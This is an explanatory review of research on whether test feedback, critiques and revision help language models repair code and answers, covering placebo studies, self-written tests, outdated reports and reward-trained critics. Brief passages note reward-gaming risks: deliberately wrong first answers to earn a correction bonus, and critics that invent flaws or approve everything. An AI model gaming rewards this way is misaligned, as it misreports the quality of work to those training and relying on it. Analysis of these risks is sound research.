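When a program fails a test, a coding assistant usually shows the model the program and the test result and asks for a correction. If the next version works, the test result may have helped, or the model may only have needed another try. In an early study of this problem, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson and colleagues (2023) found that repair was often no better than generating new programs from scratch with the same model, once the compute used for feedback was counted.

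*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) used a placebo to separate the two explanations. It tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 cases in which the same model had failed all eight earlier attempts. The model made four more attempts at each case under each of five conditions. A case counted as solved if at least one of the four programs passed both the original tests and additional tests that never appeared in the prompts.

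| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a blind retry) | 26 |
| Its failed program and up to six failed tests | 26 |
| The failed tests only | 15 |
| Its failed program and a placebo | 11 |
| Its failed program only | 8 |

The placebo was a list of generic requirements, with as many items as the list of failed tests but no information about the task. The models solved 22 cases with the real tests but not the placebo, and 7 with the placebo but not the real tests. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the content of the tests seems to have helped. But blind retries solved as many cases as retries with the real tests, so the content only made up for the harm of showing the failed program.

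The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites this study for the idea that feedback helps by refuting the program. The evidence for that idea is fragile, because İşcan chose the comparisons after an earlier run on the same 290 cases, and the placebo did better than the real tests in a separate sample of 60 cases.

A follow-up, *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), gave a small model information about error patterns learned from earlier failures. On 40 hard cases, the model solved 10 with the real patterns and 12 with a placebo. After training on the error information, it solved 8, the same number as without the training. It solved 10 after training on errors matched to the wrong tasks. These counts are too small to show that the content of the error information is useless, and they include programs that passed only the visible tests.

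*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested somewhat larger models on 378 short Python tasks. If the first program failed, the model had up to eight more attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Blind retries | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
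| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a written diagnosis before each repair | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, repair with test output scored 12.2 points higher than making no further attempt but 6.1 points lower than blind retries. Test output was never significantly better than the bare notice. With the written diagnosis, which is a self-critique, the largest model scored 0.8 points higher than with blind retries, but that difference could be chance, and the diagnosis method used 2.5 times as many tokens.

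Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, meaning the model stays close to its failed program. When the model was shown that program, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of blind retries. The loss was smaller for models with better first attempts, partly because they had fewer failed tasks to retry. But the loss also shrank as a share of failed tasks, from about 17% for the weakest model tested to 7% for the strongest.

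A model can start afresh and still use feedback. In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (Li, Wu and Boulet, 2026), GPT-3.5 rewrote its wrong answers from scratch using notes on similar mistakes. It averaged 76.9%, compared with 70.7% for Reflexion, which revises the old answer. Both methods used the answer key to decide which answers to redo. A stronger model had written the notes, so the gain can't be credited to the fresh start alone.

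### Good feedback that goes unused

Larger models may make better use of specific feedback. GPT-4 solved more of Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld problems when a program pointed out its first error than when it started over. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave large models even richer feedback and tested how much of it they could use.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, answered questions from nine datasets. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake and the model could try again, up to ten times. GPT-4.1 mini had the right answer and, for some datasets, a full solution, but a filter masked the final answer in its feedback. The models revised only wrong answers, so revision could not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

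Detailed explanations helped much more than a bare statement that the answer was wrong. They raised Maverick's final score by 26.7 points, to 73.3%, on competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024), and by 10.6 points, to 96.5%, on GPQA science questions. But an explanation based on the full solution can reveal part of it, so the gain may come partly from hints.

All the models still fell short of the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues calculated for a model that used all the feedback. Even the best were 15% to 25% below it on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. The table shows why Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, still had wrong answers at the end, with each reason given as a percentage of the unsolved questions.

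| Dataset | Model failed to use good feedback | Feedback was wrong or unclear | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 62.8 | 30.8 | 6.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 71.7 | 28.3 | 0 |
| GPQA | 85.7 | 14.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's o4-mini assigned the categories and agreed with human annotators on 96% of a sample. The highest percentages may rest on very few questions. For example, six failures out of seven would produce the GPQA figures. The third column shows that knowing the right answer doesn't guarantee a good critique.

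Jiang and colleagues call the first category "feedback resistance", but it would also include a model that understood the criticism and couldn't make the correction. They found no clear link between failure and the model's initial confidence, the familiarity of the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Different models got stuck on different questions. On multiple-choice questions, models often repeated an option they had been told was wrong. It helped to generate 25 answers and discard those already tried, but this didn't close the gap.

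### Tests that a model writes for itself

A developer fixing a bug often has no test for it, so a coding agent may have to write one. The test result then comes from running the code, but the definition of correct behavior comes from the model. For example, if the model overlooks a bug that occurs only with an empty list, both its fix and its test may omit that case.

In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by separating test writing from repair. One copy of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model writes a test from the bug report and the original code, without seeing the repair. The test must fail on the original code, and nobody can change it afterwards. Another copy writes the repair and can revise it up to five times using the test's output. The bug counts as fixed if the final repair passes the project's own hidden tests.

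The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects. A test counts as valid if it fails on the original code and passes on the reference repair. All figures are percentages.

| Who wrote the test | Valid tests | Bugs fixed by the original repair model | Bugs fixed after repair training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen before test training | 22.2 | 57.3 | 64.6 |
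| Qwen after test training | 62.2 | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8 | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| The project's developers | – | 69.4 | 77.6 |

Tests from the untrained Qwen model made repair worse, even though the test writer never saw the repair. The score can fall only if wrong tests reject good repairs and the revisions then spoil them, so the drop is evidence that invalid tests do harm. Shared mistakes can't explain it, because a test that shares the repair's mistake lets the faulty repair through unchanged, just as if there were no test. The harm from shared mistakes therefore remains unmeasured.

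Training improved the tests considerably. The model was first trained to imitate examples from a stronger model, then trained with rewards. A valid test earned between 0.2 and 1 point, depending on how well it separated good repairs from bad ones in a set of up to eight example repairs. This reward does not measure whether a test checks required behaviour that every example repair gets right. In use, no reference repair is available, so the system checks only that the test fails on the original code.

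The repair model earned 1.5 points for fixing the bug on the first attempt, 1 point for fixing it after a revision, and 0.2 for passing the test it was working with but failing the full set, so leaving a mistake to fix later earned it less. The combined rise from 61.2% to 72.6% also reflects extra computation, which Tao and colleagues didn't give the system without tests.

A strong model can benefit from its own tests. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 85.7% of the bugs with them, up from 81.5%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, its own tests raised its score only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the developers' tests raised it to 73.4%, possibly because fixing those bugs requires more separate changes in behaviour, which a single focused test may not cover.

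Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, add a safeguard against bad revisions. A model writes one functional test and one security test before any code exists. The system keeps a repair only if it improves the result on one test without worsening the other. In separate tests, repair raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by up to 6.7%. A repair can still break behaviour that neither of the model's tests covers.

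### Reports about an older version of the program

A test report can be accurate and still mislead if the program has changed since the test ran. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) describe a cipher function that should have shifted letters by 4 places but shifted them by 12. After the function was corrected, they showed a 7-billion-parameter model the old failure report as if it described the current code. The model restored the shift of 12 in all five runs.

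To measure how often this happens, the team took one wrong and one right version of each of 27 short programs and had models revise each version five times. The wrong versions came from existing examples, model output and deliberate changes, so the models were not always reviewing their own work. The table gives the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| What the model saw | Wrong programs repaired, out of 135 | Right programs spoiled, out of 135 |
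|---|---|---|
| Current result, with details of failures | 120 | 4 |
| Current result, pass or fail only | 115 | 4 |
| A note that no result was available | 126 | 10 |
| Neutral text as long as a test report | 119 | 17 |
| A report on the earlier, wrong version | not tested | 34 |

After outdated reports, 25% of the correct programs became incorrect, compared with 3% after current reports. The 22-point difference is statistically significant, though the interval is wide (9 to 37 points). Some of the damage may come from any long, irrelevant text, since 13% became incorrect after neutral text. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 12 correct programs became incorrect after outdated reports and 5 after current ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

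Current results helped the larger model mainly by keeping it from breaking correct programs, since it repaired slightly more wrong ones with no result. This matters most when the code is usually right. At the rates in the table, the break-even accuracy, where revision breaks as many programs as it repairs, is about 97% with detailed current results, 93% with no result and 88% with neutral text.

Repeated revision can break a correct program even when the reports are current. Gao and colleagues forced the smaller model to revise three times. 82.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision, but only 67.3% were after the second. Although 85.3% had been correct at some point, only 69.3% were correct at the end. Letting the model decide when to stop was also unreliable, as 29.5% of the programs it accepted were wrong. Also requiring programs to pass the visible tests cut this to 2.4%.

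One remedy is to keep the last version that passed and reject any revision that fails. In a new trial with the smaller model, a system that did this and discarded outdated reports broke none of 135 correct programs, compared with 13 without these safeguards. It also repaired fewer wrong programs, 93 instead of 100. Of 270 runs, 228 ended with a correct program, up from 222, but the system accepted a correct program as finished in only 211, down from 219. These differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that guarding against damage can also block useful changes. Trials on 24 bugs in real projects were inconclusive because the agents rarely finished a repair.

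### Training a model to improve its second answer

Training might make a model better at deciding when to revise. One method is to fine-tune the model on wrong answers paired with their corrections. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that this worked well for repairing a fixed set of faulty programs but made the model worse at correcting its own.

There are two main reasons. The examples contain mistakes from an earlier version of the model, and training changes which mistakes the model makes. The model can also imitate the examples fairly well without learning to correct anything, by giving its best answer first and then barely changing it.

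The paper's alternative, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and receives rewards:

1. The model answers a problem, receives a general instruction to look for mistakes, and answers again. It therefore practises on mistakes that it currently makes.
2. In the first stage of training, right second answers earn a reward, while a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. This makes it harder to succeed by improving the first answer and repeating it.
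3. In the second stage, right answers earn a reward on both attempts, and a bonus depends on the change between them.

If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt, leaving out the penalty for drifting from the original model, is:

second-attempt reward = *r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

The constant α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 2, correcting a wrong answer earns 3 points, keeping a right answer earns 1, staying wrong earns 0 and changing a right answer to a wrong one loses 2.

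On a set of competition mathematics problems, the trained model revised its answers without help, and its second answers were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training, while changes from right answers to wrong ones fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. Most of the benefit came from leaving right answers alone.

The reward doesn't depend on why the model changed its answer, so a false criticism followed by a right answer is rewarded as much as a true one. A large bonus could also encourage the model to give wrong first answers deliberately, though the trained model's first answers were more accurate than before training.

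*ReCrit* (2026) applies a similar idea to science questions in which the model also receives a critic's response, which may oppose its first answer, support it or be neutral. The reward depends on whether the model corrects a wrong answer, keeps a right one, changes a right answer to a wrong one or stays wrong. This should discourage the model from giving up a right answer under criticism, but the reward doesn't measure whether the model responded to the critic's reasons.

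### Training critics by what happens next

A separate critic can learn from whether its advice leads to a successful repair. This avoids the cost of having people grade every critique, but the choice of reward matters:

- **Does the revised program pass?** *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sends the critique to a model that revises the code, then runs the new program. Nobody grades the critique itself, so an invented flaw can earn a reward if it prompts a successful rewrite.
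- **Is the revised answer better?** *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) generates several revisions from each critique and compares them with the original answer. The reward depends on how often the revisions are preferred, which leaves both the critique and the judge's taste unchecked.
- **Are both the verdict and the revision right?** *RefCritic* (2025) rewards the critic for judging the answer correctly and for helping another model improve it. The critic can still give a wrong reason for a right verdict. In a separate test, though, it could often identify the wrong step without having been trained on step-by-step labels.
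- **Does the advice improve the draft?** *ProCrit* (2026), which concerns sarcasm in posts with images, adds a reward when advice visibly improves a draft. It treats advice with no visible benefit as neutral, which discourages generic comments but doesn't establish that the named fault was real.

Rewarding a critic only for the final result can also make it too cautious. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that such a critic encouraged the other model to keep its answers. A critic that approves everything still earns the reward whenever the first answer was right, so approving everything earns more than criticising if criticism would spoil more right answers than it would fix wrong ones. Its method therefore trains the critic to recognise wrong answers before rewarding it for useful advice.

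*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) instead rewards the critique and the revision together, on writing tasks with no single right answer. A model judges whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the revision addresses it and whether that part of the text improves. This corrects for what outcome rewards miss only if the judge can recognise a real weakness. Shao and colleagues graded critiques of mathematical proofs with a model trained on expert judgements, which gave their grades a firmer basis.

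Knowing the right answer can make a reviewer worse at checking the reasoning. In *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), reviewers with the answer key tended to accept flawed steps in solutions that reached the right answer and reject sound steps in solutions that reached a wrong one. Models trained on the majority verdicts of 16 reviews without the key scored 67.5 out of 100 at finding the first wrong step, slightly above the 66.4 scored by models trained on reviews with it.

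### Which conditions help

The results support five conditions for using critique and revision:

- **Compare repair with fresh attempts.** For the smallest model in Verma's study, repair seemed to gain 12 points until the comparison included blind retries, which did 6 points better.
- **Check the tests before relying on them.** The same repair model fixed 57.3% of bugs with one set of generated tests and 65.3% with another, compared with 61.2% without tests.
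- **Match each report to the current program.** Outdated reports spoiled 34 of 135 right programs, and current ones spoiled 4.
- **Protect work that is already right.** SCoRe reduced harmful changes far more than it increased repairs. A rule that rejects failed revisions can also prevent damage, but may block some repairs.
- **Measure whether the model can use the feedback.** Claude 3.7 often failed to correct an answer even after a clear and accurate explanation.

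None of these experiments gave a leading 2026 model both a true critique and an equally detailed false one of the same work. The placebo studies used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the feedback for larger models often contained information from the solution. It is therefore unclear how much the truth of a critique affects the strongest models.

The training studies also don't show whether critics rewarded for successful repairs report fewer invented flaws. To find out, researchers would have to check each criticism separately, including criticisms of work that was already right. It is also unclear whether protecting earlier versions helps on long software projects, where a useful change may have to break something before a later change completes the repair.
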